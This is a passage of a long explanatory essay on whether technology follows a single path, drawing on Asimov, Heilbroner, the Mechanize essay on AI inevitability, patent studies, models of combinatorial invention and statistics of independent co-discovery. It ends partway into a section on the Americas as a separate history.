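# Does technology follow a single path, and does speeding up AI now speed up what comes later?

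## The claim that technology has one path

On the single-path view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses, and people can change only how fast this happens. A line attributed to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov fits this view. He supposedly wrote that there is a "single light of science" and that "to brighten it anywhere is to brighten it everywhere". On the branching view, each stage of technology makes more new technologies possible than people can pursue, and early choices and accidents help decide which ones they develop. On this view, speeding up one technology can change which later ones appear, as well as how soon. Historians and economists have long argued about this. The argument now matters in practice because some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) describe their work as hastening something that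 will happen anyway.

It is uncertain whether Asimov wrote the line. The quotation site Quotewise prints it with no source. Today in Science History's *Isaac Asimov Quotes on Science* cites only page 578 of *The Gigantic Book of Teachers' Wisdom*, a 2007 anthology by Erin Gruwell and Frank McCourt, published fifteen years after Asimov's death. No original publication has been found. Quotewise also gives no source for a longer passage, in which a light in one corner brightens a whole room. The closest line with a better source is an epigraph from Asimov's own 1988 book of science quotations, which appears in Today in Science History's *Isaac Asimov Quotes on Knowledge*. It makes the weaker claim that an increase in knowledge anywhere "helps pave the way" for an increase everywhere.

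### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence suggests three separate claims. The first is that discoveries come in a fixed sequence. The second is that humanity ends up with the same technologies whatever route it takes. The third is that research in one field or firm benefits research in another, an effect called spillover. In its strong form, this third claim holds that an advance anywhere speeds up progress everywhere. Any one of the three can be true while the other two are false, though they are easy to confuse.

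Suppose that mills can develop only in a fixed order: hand-mill, steam-mill, electric mill. A society may still never get past the hand-mill, so the order doesn't determine the end point. Its progress in astronomy also may not improve its mills.

Technology can have a fixed end point without developing in a fixed order. Surveyors who eventually chart every island in an ocean end up with the same map whichever island they visit first, and a chart of one island doesn't help them draw the next.

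*Of what use?*, a 1974 essay by Asimov that the website Speaking of Research reposted in 2012, describes a good case of spillover without the other two. Thomas Edison sealed a metal wire into a light bulb near the filament, hoping to make the filament last longer. The wire did not help, but Edison noticed that a current crossed the vacuum from the filament to the wire. He patented the effect in 1884 without seeing any use for it. Physicists then discovered electrons, which explained the current. In 1904 John Ambrose Fleming, who had once worked in Edison's London office, used the effect in a device that let current through in only one direction. In 1906 Lee De Forest modified the device so that it could also amplify, which produced the radio tube that radio and later television depended on. Work on lighting therefore helped broadcasting, but the tube does not determine whether radio or television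 comes first, or whether a society that has one ever develops the other.

Asimov concluded that nobody can foresee such consequences in detail. This is a weaker claim than saying that the order is open, since a sequence could be fixed and still be hidden from the people moving along it. His examples also support "everywhere" less than they seem to. In "The Useful Ivory Tower", an essay in *66 Essays on the Past Present Future* (1993), he credits the germ theory of disease, which Louis Pasteur established in the 1860s, to the lenses through which the Dutch draper Anton van Leeuwenhoek saw tiny creatures in ditch water in 1677. That spillover took almost two centuries. Early in the essay he insists that knowledge "cannot fail to be useful", but a few pages later he argues only that if one per cent of it proves useful, that will repay the whole investment.

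Success stories picked with hindsight also cannot show what would have happened without the discoverer. If Leeuwenhoek had stuck to selling cloth, someone else with a good lens might have looked at ditch water a few years later. A believer in the single path would expect this, and would say that Leeuwenhoek changed only the date of the discovery.

### The single path in 2025 and in 1967

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strong modern version of this claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation to a first approximation, so humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone now decides. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor. In their view,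 AI that fully replaces human labour is inevitable, and the only real choice is whether to hasten its arrival or wait for others to build it.

The three authors write for Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, which the essay calls inevitable. The page ends with a hiring notice inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but readers should know about it.

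The essay claims that technology has both a fixed order and a fixed end point, and the support for each claim is different. For the order, Barnett and colleagues rely on what they call a dependency tree or tech tree, which links each technology to the earlier ones it requires, such as the telescope to lens grinding or electric lighting to electricity generation. They hold that people discover this tree rather than design it. Many supporters of the branching view could agree, because the tree shows what a society needs before it can develop a technology, but not whether it will develop it.

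They support their claim about the end point with a separate argument about competition. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, they argue, attempts to prevent it will fail because those who adopt it pull ahead of those who refuse. This claim is narrower than the one about the whole course of civilisation, since it covers only technologies with large, fast benefits and no good substitutes. They think AI is such a technology, and their conclusion about AI depends mostly on this argument. Someone could accept that each technology depends on earlier ones in the way they describe and still doubt that development must reach that end point.

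Almost sixty years earlier, the economist Robert Heilbroner put forward a more careful version of this claim. *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) begins with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. From this remark Heilbroner took the questions of why technology develops in the sequence it does and how far a given technology shapes the society around it. The term "technological determinism" covers answers to both, but only the question about sequence bears directly on whether technology has a single path. Heilbroner believed that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society cannot reach the steam-mill before it has passed through the hand-mill, the hydroelectric plant before it has mastered steam, or nuclear power before it has used electricity.

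The best known of Heilbroner's three pieces of evidence is independent co-discovery, where two or more people make the same discovery without knowing of each other's work. He also pointed to the absence of technological leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. This is good evidence that inventions have prerequisites but poor evidence for a single path, because a society in 1500 could have had several possible next steps and still have been a long way from electricity.

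Heilbroner's remaining evidence was that technology is predictable. He thought many scientists would be willing to forecast in general terms what technology could do twenty-five or even fifty years ahead. But their willingness to forecast is weak evidence that they would be right. In a footnote, he referred to a catalogue of "chastening mistakes" by earlier forecasters, and added that modern forecasters project likely avenues of advance without trying to predict which specific machines will be feasible.

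Another of Heilbroner's footnotes may support the other side more than his own. To show that inventions arrive in clusters and not at random, he quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying, at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Such clusters do suggest a common cause. But if there are 21 ways to fly, we can safely predict that humanity will learn to fly without knowing which kind of flying machine will become common. Both Heilbroner and the Mechanize essay qualify their claims with the word "roughly", and the strength of those claims depends on how much variation the word allows. Describing technology more coarsely makes it easier to defend the idea of a single path, but we then learn less from that idea about the world people will live in.

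Heilbroner saw two constraints behind the evidence, the stock of knowledge at a given time and what he called material competence. Hero of Alexandria depicted a steam machine in antiquity, but as an expensive toy. An engine that delivers power economically requires large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble getting the piston to fit the cylinder. Many industries also have to alter their products to suit a new machine, which takes specialised firms and capital that builds up slowly. This argument seems to be the most persuasive part of the article. It explains why steam power had to wait for metalworking, though it does not show that metalworking could lead only to steam power.

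Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question, said that his evidence made at best a prima facie case, and admitted that anyone who reasons about technical sequences can easily mistake "after" for "because of". He also limited the claim to societies that want to develop a technology of production. The classical Chinese, in his account, built up technical expertise in some fields but neglected production. He accepted that rewards and policy steer technology. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America, where the government supported them, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. So Heilbroner defended a fixed order but left the end point largely open, because societies may stop and they choose where to apply the technology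 they have.

*Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994) reprinted Heilbroner's article, which was by then a classic and had renewed the debate among historians of technology. The article differs most sharply from the 2025 essay on incentives. Barnett and colleagues treat economic incentives as unavoidable, much like physical constraints, while Heilbroner treated them as the product of a period. He argued that technology looks like an outside force in market societies that have released technical change before building any institutions capable of guiding it, and will continue to until the public has far more control over technology than it had in 1967. If he was right, a society that lacks this control might still gain it, whereas Barnett and colleagues' view implies that no institution would make much difference in the long run.

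### An earlier date and a faster rate

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, argues that how a change happens matters even when the outcome is fixed. Its writer makes this argument despite being a self-described technodeterminist, who thinks that how people produce things largely predicts what their society is like. The reply gives the example of the British Empire, which it says was always going to end. America left quickly, Canada and Australia gained independence through a slow transfer of power, and in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours as a result.

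The writer calls this path dependence, which means that the later course of a process depends on early events, including accidental ones. The comparison comes from politics and proves nothing about inventions, but it shows how much a phrase like "the same end" can leave out.

People who hold the single-path view can still disagree about timing, where a time shift differs from a faster rate. A time shift brings every later event forward by the same amount without changing their order. A faster rate shortens the gaps between events, so the lead over the old schedule keeps growing. The following example uses three hypothetical technologies, A, B and C, due in 2034, 2040 and 2060.

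| | Original schedule | Time shift of two years | Double rate from 2030 | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2034 | 2032 | 2032 | 2040 |
| B | 2040 | 2038 | 2035 | 2034 |
| C | 2060 | 2058 | 2045 | never |

A arrives in 2032, two years early, under both the time shift and the doubled rate, so an observer that year could not tell from A alone which was happening. C arrives two years early under the time shift but fifteen years early under the doubled rate. In the last column, the order changes and one technology drops out, which the single-path view rules out.

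A temporary increase in the rate of research becomes a fixed time shift once it ends. If research runs at *k* times its normal pace for *T* years and then returns to normal, it does *kT* years of normal work in *T* years, so everything later arrives (*k* − 1)*T* years early. Doubling the pace for two years makes later work arrive two years early. This assumes that the later pace doesn't depend on the earlier increase.

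The gaps matter to anyone preparing for what comes next. In the table, six years separate A from B under the time shift, but only three under the doubled rate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a far more extreme case, in which a century of discoveries, including quantum theory, the structure of DNA and the atomic bomb, is compressed into a decade. At that rate, inventions that once came ten years apart would come one year apart, and parliaments and courts would not necessarily work ten times faster.

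If the single-path view is correct, people can choose only when technologies arrive. The argument for speed is then that the benefits come sooner. Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation could bring medical cures that greatly extend the lives of people alive today, some of whom might die before the cures arrived if automation were delayed. *Water Above the Ocean* agrees that delay would lead to deaths, but replies that greater speed leaves society less time to adapt and plan, which raises every risk of the transition. The two sides could disagree about this even if they both thought the order of inventions was fixed.

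If technology can follow different paths, people who advance AI are partly responsible for which kinds of AI get built and what follows from them, as well as for when AI arrives. The researcher Katja Grace argues that speeding up AI also changes its direction.

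## How prerequisites limit the order of inventions

A technology tree fixes the order of two inventions only when one requires the other, directly or through intermediate steps. The telescope and the electric light, two examples from Barnett and colleagues, each have prerequisites, but neither requires the other, so the tree allows either to come first.

The tree is a graph in which an arrow runs from each technology to every technology that requires it. The arrows never form a loop, because nothing can be its own prerequisite. "Tree" is slightly misleading, since the branches of a real tree never rejoin, while many inventions have prerequisites in several fields. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, give the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. It requires fine control of heating and cooling, which involves computers,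 and a way to isolate short pieces of DNA, which draws on chemical engineering.

### Counting the possible orders

A graph of prerequisites fixes a partial order, which means it determines which invention comes first in some pairs but not in others. Suppose there are two chains of three inventions, and each invention requires the one before it in its chain. If no arrow connects the chains, people can complete the six inventions in 20 different orders, which is the number of ways to choose three of the six places for the first chain.

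Now suppose that B1 also requires A2. A1 and A2 must then come first, and the three B inventions must follow in their own sequence. Only A3 can move. It can come before B1 or after any one of the three B inventions, so 4 orders remain. The effect of a cross-link depends heavily on where it falls:

| Cross-links between the chains | Possible orders |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| B3 requires A1 | 19 |
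| B1 requires A1 | 10 |
| Each B requires the A with the same number | 5 |
| B1 requires A2 | 4 |
| B1 requires A3 | 1 |

Adding a prerequisite link never creates new possible orders, so a densely linked technology tree allows fewer orders than a sparse one, especially if the first invention in one chain requires a late one in another. The number of possible orders also grows quickly as chains get longer. Two unlinked chains of ten inventions each allow 184,756 orders. The single-path view would follow from the tree alone only if real technologies were very densely linked.

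People can easily overestimate how many prerequisites an invention has, because the historical record contains only the order in which things were actually invented. Heilbroner put steam before the hydroelectric plant, but a hydroelectric plant has no steam engine in it. If steam had to come first, the reason must be indirect, such as the need for the machine-making industry that grew up around steam engines. A society that built such an industry in some other way could develop hydroelectric power without the steam engine.

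### Inventions as combinations of older ones

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the set of things that could come next the "adjacent possible". *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2014) defines it as everything "one step away from what actually exists". In the example where B1 requires A2, the adjacent possible contains only A1 at first, then only A2, and then both A3 and B1, so inventors have no choice about what comes next until the third step.

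Most accounts describe such a step as combining things people already have. Kauffman (2019), in *Innovation and The Evolution of the Economic Web*, describes the Wright brothers' aeroplane as a light petrol engine, an airfoil, bicycle wheels and a propeller, and the printing press as a wine press plus movable type. *Scientific Creativity* reports an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions that broke all 200 down into combinations. The lack of exceptions may mainly show how loosely the word "combination" applies.

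*Recombinant Growth*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (1998), models economic growth as driven by new ideas that come from combining old ones. It compares this process to an agricultural research station crossing plant varieties to get better ones. In the model, as *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains, people take two existing ideas, spend money on research and, with luck, get a new idea that they can combine with others in turn. Weitzman's example was Edison, who tried thousands of materials in his search for a light bulb filament.

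The number of possible combinations grows extremely fast. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) studies a simple model of this growth, named after the Theory of the Adjacent Possible. Suppose a society has *M* things, none of them fall out of use, and people make a fraction *α* of all possible combinations of two or more. At the next step, the society has *M* + *α*(2ᴹ − *M* − 1) things. If people make every combination, two things become three, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸. This counts some combinations more than once, but without the repeats the sequence still runs 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10¹⁷. A low success rate only delays the explosion, which takes five steps from two things if people make every combination, 85 if they make one in a hundred and about 7,800 if they make one in ten thousand.

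Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones, not our ability to generate them. If so, an advanced economy always has more possible next steps than it can take, as the branching view holds. But these models count combinations without accounting for which are worth having. A supporter of the single path can accept that the number of combinations is enormous and reply that only a few work well, and that people who want money or power will find those few.

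Kauffman doubts that anyone could count the useful combinations even in principle. He imagines a Lego world with loose blocks in the middle, surrounded by a ring of everything a builder can make in one move, then a ring of everything that takes two moves, and so on. The rules determine what belongs in each ring. He argues that the real economy has no such rules, because nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver. A man in a crowded Tokyo flat found a new use for his iPhone when he copied his books with it so that he could sell them and free up space. He then made a business of doing the same for other families. We can calculate the chance of 540 heads in 1,000 coin tosses because we know every possible outcome, but we don't know the possible outcomes of invention. If Kauffman is right, people can draw a complete technology tree only for the past. This makes the single-path view hard to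 check in advance, though it doesn't make the view false.

Tria and colleagues model early accidents by drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each ball goes back with extra copies of itself, and the first time a colour comes up, several new colours go in as well. The colours that can appear later therefore depend on earlier draws. The model reproduces broad statistical patterns in Wikipedia edits, online tags, the words of books and people's listening habits, but this is weak evidence about machines or medicines. Kauffman also objects that each new colour descends from a single earlier colour, whereas real goods often combine several. The urn is therefore like a technology tree with no cross-links, so the model assumes the openness that defenders of the branching view need to establish.

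### Two centuries of American patents

Youn and colleagues used US patents from 1790 to 2010 to measure how many of the possible combinations of technologies inventors have used. Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, and the system has about 161,000 codes in 474 classes. One code, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. About 77 per cent of the patents have at least two codes. The share with only one code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent by 2010.

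For almost the whole period, about 60 per cent of new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, and about 40 per cent repeated an existing one. But new codes became much rarer after about 1870. There were already about 150,000 by the late nineteenth century, and only some 11,000 were added in the century that produced the transistor and genetic engineering, which seems surprisingly few. This suggests that the codes describe fairly general functions, so the finding that modern invention mostly recombines old technologies depends partly on how examiners define a technology.

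Inventors have used only a small share of the possible combinations of codes. Youn and colleagues estimate that when 10,000 codes existed, about a million combinations were possible and patents had used about 10,000 of them, or one per cent. The true share may be even smaller. Their estimate depends heavily on the average number of codes per patent, which was low. Ten thousand codes make about 50 million pairs, and 10,000 combinations would be only 0.02 per cent of those. The gap between possible and used combinations has widened since, because patents now combine more codes.

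The 40 per cent reuse rate is far too high for a random search, so something guides inventors. Youn and colleagues suggest several explanations for why so many combinations go unused, and do not choose between them. Many combinations would be useless, such as an espresso-making toothbrush. Skills, professions and markets may keep inventors to familiar combinations, early events may have steered them, or the technologies themselves may restrict what fits together. If nearly all the unused combinations are useless, technology could still follow a single path. But if habit and accident explain much of why they go unused, other histories could have produced quite different inventions. Older codes do not get noticeably more use, which counts a little against accident. However, this finding concerns general building blocks, and an early lead might still matter between rival designs.

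The patents also give a rough idea of how often inventions link different fields. Among patents with several classification codes, about 44 per cent draw all of them from one class, so more than half combine classes. This fits a tree of prerequisites with many cross-links, which would support the single-path view. But an invention that combines two technologies may not have needed both. For example, an inventor who used a motor to drive a pump might have been able to use a windmill instead.

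Patents cannot establish which links are requirements. The codes cover only what is new about an invention, not all the parts it depends on. Nobody can patent an aeroplane as such, and the Wright brothers' 1906 patent covers a method of controlling one. A citation from one patent to another marks a legal boundary between them, not descent. The study also leaves out unpatented inventions and does not measure importance, so a minor improvement to a hinge counts as much as the laser. It also does not show how long a useful combination went untried.

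### How soon inventions follow

That delay matters because Barnett and colleagues also argue that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. If every invention appeared as soon as its last prerequisite did, the tree would also determine when each invention appeared, and even inventions with no link between them would come in a fixed order.

Besides independent co-discovery, their evidence includes GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that the computing power to train a model of that level first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later.

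The example is fair, but the conditions were favourable. OpenAI was already building ever larger language models and knew how it would use more computing power as soon as it could get it. Nvidia's revenue also reflects what customers chose to buy. To the extent that they bought chips to train AI, the prerequisite arrived partly because people wanted the invention. A short delay under these conditions is weak evidence that inventions nobody is looking for would also follow quickly.

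The bicycle took much longer. Shortly before 1820, Karl von Drais built a heavy wooden two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with his feet. According to IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way*, he covered nearly 16 kilometres on it in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage. A practical means of propulsion did not appear until 1866, although engineers worked on locomotives and steamships in the decades between. Roots of Progress' *Why did we wait so long for the bicycle?* (2019) notes that the machine needed no science and apparently no brilliant insight.

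The bicycle may have come late because a prerequisite was missing. Roots of Progress lists better iron refining, cheap steel and the ability to make hollow tubes, all of which came in the nineteenth century, and IEEE Spectrum mentions the shortage of good roads. These probably explain why a cheap and comfortable bicycle came late, but not why so few people experimented. A builder can make the frame of wood, leave out the gears, and use a belt or treadles instead of a chain.

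John Kay's flying shuttle, invented in the 1730s, depended even less on recent advances. It greatly increased the productivity of weaving, which people had been doing for some five thousand years, and it took only a little extra wood and string and no new materials or science. The historian Anton Howes gives this example in a passage quoted in Capitalism Magazine's *Howes: Innovation is the Exception, Not The Rule*. In *Is Innovation in Human Nature?*, he argues that people often fail to innovate simply because it never occurs to them, and that they pick up the habit of looking for improvements from others. The shuttle's late invention is hard to reconcile with the view of Barnett and colleagues that the kind of economic advantage it offered makes a technology hard to resist.

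It is hard to prove that an invention could have come earlier. The Roots of Progress gives the example of the electronic computer, which depended on the amplifying vacuum tube that De Forest developed in 1906. ENIAC, an early one, used more than 17,000 tubes. Perhaps after 1907 only a key insight was missing, or perhaps engineers also had to wait for more reliable tubes. The site reports no known failed attempt to build such a computer with worse tubes. Such an attempt would be useful evidence because it would show that someone had the idea but lacked the parts.

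Defenders of the claim that an invention appears soon after its prerequisites are in place can explain any late invention by naming one more prerequisite, such as smooth roads, willing buyers or the habit of seeking improvements that Howes describes. If the list can include someone thinking of the idea and wanting to pursue it, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. To test it, we would have to list the prerequisites without looking at when the invention appeared.

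A prerequisite sets the earliest possible date for an invention but does not guarantee that the invention will follow. The actual date also depends on demand, money, complementary products and somebody having the idea. In Kauffman's account of computing, the mainframe enabled the personal computer but did not cause it, by creating a market that the smaller machine could enter.

These delays can decide the order. Suppose A1 and B1 in the two unlinked chains become possible in the same year. If each A invention appears two years after it becomes possible, as GPT-4 did, and each B invention appears fifty years after, roughly as bicycle pedals did, then all of chain A is complete before B1 exists. If the delays are swapped, all of chain B comes first, even though the tree is the same.

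We can't infer how common long delays are from GPT-4 or the flying shuttle, because each side picked examples that suited its argument. A fair test would need a sample of inventions chosen without knowledge of their delays. Delays may well be shorter now than in Kay's time, since far more people and companies make a living by looking for inventions. But even with delays of only a year or two, inventions that become possible at about the same time could arrive in either order.

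## Inventions made twice, and societies that developed apart

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France worked out how to make aluminium cheaply, without knowing of each other's work. Both dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passed an electric current through it. Smelters all over the world still use this process. Such coincidences need an explanation if prerequisites leave the order of inventions fairly open.

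Barnett and colleagues cite inventions made twice to support their claim that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. One example is the telephone. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a notice that an inventor was still working on a device) for an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Barnett and colleagues also argue that societies with no contact for thousands of years ended up with much the same basic technology.

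### How often people make the same discovery

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known early list of co-discoveries, with 148 cases, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They thought people's ideas come largely from their surroundings. In *The theory of multiples*, Goforth gives the example of four astronomers who each discovered sunspots in 1611. Telescope lenses had just become good enough to show small details on the sun, and Copernicus had given astronomers a new reason to care about it.

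In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1961) collected more than 260 cases and argued that it is normal in science for more than one person to make the same discovery independently. Discoveries made only once were, in his words, "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". He thought many of them look unique only because scientists usually drop a problem when they read that someone else has solved it.

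This is plausible, but it makes Merton's claim hard to test. If a discovery made only once is treated as one that others would have made too, almost no evidence could count against him. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) reports that critics complained the theory doesn't explain single discoveries.

Lists of co-discoveries also can't show how common co-discovery is. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy points out that they prove only that it is possible, because nobody drew up a matching list of discoveries made once. He reviews newer studies that start from a whole field or a large sample. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) takes a similar approach to famous inventions.

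| What researchers counted | Size of sample | Share with independent co-discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Current projects of academics in four sciences, 1966 | 1,947 academics | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | almost the whole field | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, from 2007 | 3,488 terms | up to 5.6% |
| US patents applied for in 1996–2012 | 6.3 million patents | about 0.02% |
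| Famous inventions, 1800–1970 | about 190 inventions | 38%, or 55% with failed attempts and earlier descriptions |

The 1966 figure comes from a survey in which Warren Hagstrom asked respondents whether someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Only 1.2 per cent said yes. Clancy roughly doubles this because respondents were, on average, about halfway through their projects.

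The protein study, by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, has the cleanest data. Structural biologists deposit each structure in a confidential database before they publish it, so the database also records the team that finished second. The figure for technical terms is probably too high, because it counts words that more than one paper introduced in the same year, and sometimes the same author wrote those papers.

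Patents give by far the lowest rate. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to whoever invented something first, so the patent office held a formal contest when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such contests between 1998 and 2014. This count probably misses some duplicate inventions, because an inventor who learns that a rival has already applied has little reason to file. Michaël Bikard, who studies co-discovery in science, writes for INSEAD Knowledge that several teams can share credit in science but not in the patent system. He identifies co-discoveries by looking for pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million medical and biological papers, but his method misses papers that few people cite.

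Potter took his inventions from a Wikipedia timeline and searched for rivals to each inventor. He found some plausibly independent effort in 105 cases, and a rival success or near-success in 72. The rate of rival efforts changed little between 1800 and 1970, and was similar for electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions. Often, many people wanted the same machine. For example, inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831.

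The gap between 3 per cent and 38 per cent probably exists because important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that more than one team solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, as it might be for an important idea, this falls to 12 per cent. He concludes that the central discoveries are fairly secure, but the lesser ones that branch off from them are not. He thinks the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance people see only afterwards.

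Potter is less worried about these, because his list includes some of them, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of co-discovery. He admits this is weak evidence, since he did not separate them from inventions people already wanted.

### How many discoverers to expect

Suppose many people each have a small chance of making a discovery, and none of them affects the others. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare, independent events. If the average number of discoverers is *μ*, the chance of exactly *k* discoverers is e^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*k* / *k*!.

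The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used this formula to explain co-discovery. In *Creativity in Science* (2004), he argues that chance is the primary cause of discovery, and that logic, genius and the spirit of the times matter mainly because they help or constrain how people combine ideas by chance. On this account, co-discoveries do not show that a discovery was inevitable, just as two people can choose the same lottery numbers without anything forcing them to.

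If a potential discovery has an average of one discoverer, the chance that nobody makes it is e^(−1), or 37 per cent. The chance of exactly one discoverer is also 37 per cent, which leaves 26 per cent for two or more. A historian in such a world could find many co-discoveries even though people would be missing more than a third of what they could have found.

| | Average of one discoverer | Average of three discoverers |
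|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes the discovery | 37% | 5% |
| One person makes it | 37% | 15% |
| More than one person makes it | 26% | 80% |
| Nobody makes it, after a laboratory that supplied a tenth of the average closes | 41% | 7% |
| Nobody makes it, after a laboratory that supplied half of the average closes | 61% | 22% |

The 41 per cent in the table is also the chance that nobody else made a given discovery made by the smaller laboratory. For one ordinary researcher, who supplies only a tiny part of the average, that chance is about 37 per cent when the average is one and 5 per cent when it is three, so others would also make roughly 63 or 95 per cent of the researcher's discoveries. People who say "someone else would have built it" are in effect claiming that the average for their project is high.

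In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) thought that others would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of them to do it, which fits this model. He also warned funders against treating duplicate research as waste, because a discovery that looked inevitable may no longer be so if they support only one team working on the problem. In the model, reducing the expected number of discoverers from three to one raises the chance of missing the discovery from 5 to 37 per cent.

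The model leaves out how researchers react to each other. When a laboratory closes, its rivals may take over its research problems, which reduces the loss. But if they relied on its methods, the loss is larger. "Missed" means only missed during the period in question, so somebody may still make the discovery later.

We can estimate the average, *μ*, from co-discoveries alone. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of threefold to twofold discoveries is *μ*/3. Merton had 179 twofold and 51 threefold discoveries, which gives an average of about 0.85 and implies that people missed about 43 per cent of possible discoveries. However, comparing his 17 fourfold discoveries with the threefold ones gives an average of about 1.3, and comparing his 6 fivefold discoveries with the fourfold ones gives about 1.8. If every discovery had the same average, these estimates should agree. The numbers are small,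 and collectors may more easily notice discoveries that many people made, but we would also expect this rise if some discoveries attract far more people than others.

The number of missed discoveries depends heavily on how evenly the expected discoverers are spread. Suppose one discovery in ten has 5.5 expected discoverers and the rest have 0.5 each. The average is still one, but people miss 55 per cent of all discoveries instead of 37 per cent, though they miss almost none of the popular ones.

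### Whether co-discovery supports a single path

Co-discoverers share a great deal even if they never meet. Merton himself said that scientists who are far apart still respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. Hall and Héroult could draw on the same chemistry and electrical technology, and both knew that cheap aluminium would sell. Their success shows that two people in similar circumstances can make the same invention, but not that those circumstances were inevitable.

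A defender of the single path can reasonably reply that the circumstances were largely made up of earlier inventions, many of which also had several would-be inventors, so the same argument applies at each step back. But this works only if the chance of success at every step is very high. If an invention depends on twenty earlier ones, and people have a 95 per cent chance of making each in time, the chance that they make all twenty in time is only 36 per cent.

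Wars have provided a partial test by separating scientists who used to read each other's work. Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. After the war began, the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. The two sides' paper titles also became less alike each year until the war ended, and did not fully converge afterwards. Different wartime needs may explain some of this divergence, but we would not expect it if each side had simply continued along the same path.

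During the Cold War, the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that worked on subjects Americans studied much less. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. Yet according to Clancy, the arrival of Soviet mathematics did not obviously transform American mathematics. Perhaps the most important results had already crossed the Iron Curtain, or mathematicians on both sides had found them.

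Inventions described as the same can also differ. Louis Daguerre and Henry Talbot both invented photography, but Daguerre produced a single picture on a metal plate, while Talbot made a paper negative from which he could print many copies. Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons invented different types of steam turbine. Potter could not decide whether Gray had seriously tried to build a telephone or had only described one. Some supposed co-discoverers also did not work independently. Thomas Hancock apparently started work on vulcanised rubber after he obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

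Making pictures on metal plates leads to different industries than making negatives does, although defenders of the single path can reply, as with the 21 ways to fly, that humanity would have learned to take photographs either way.

Finally, nobody can list the discoveries that people could have made but didn't. Merton acknowledged that we usually don't even know how many people worked on a problem and failed. Simonton's formula is one way to estimate what is missing, but the estimate depends heavily on how evenly people spread their efforts.

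Even when several people invent something independently at about the same time, it may have been possible long before. Charles Townes developed the maser, which amplifies microwaves and was a forerunner of the laser, at about the same time as Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, who worked independently in Moscow. Yet the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter's summary of work by the historian Joan Bromberg, who found that the maser's scientific and technical predecessors existed for decades before Townes combined them. This delay is consistent with the view that inventions come eventually, but not with the view that they come as soon as they are possible. Delays of that length are enough to change the order of inventions.

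### The Americas as a separate history

Hall and Héroult lived in the same scientific world, so evidence about a different history has to come from societies that developed apart. The Americas are the best large example. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the two had in common, including irrigation, terraced fields, cities with street grids, the concept of zero, dyed cotton clothing, currency, monumental buildings, bureaucracies and standing armies. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

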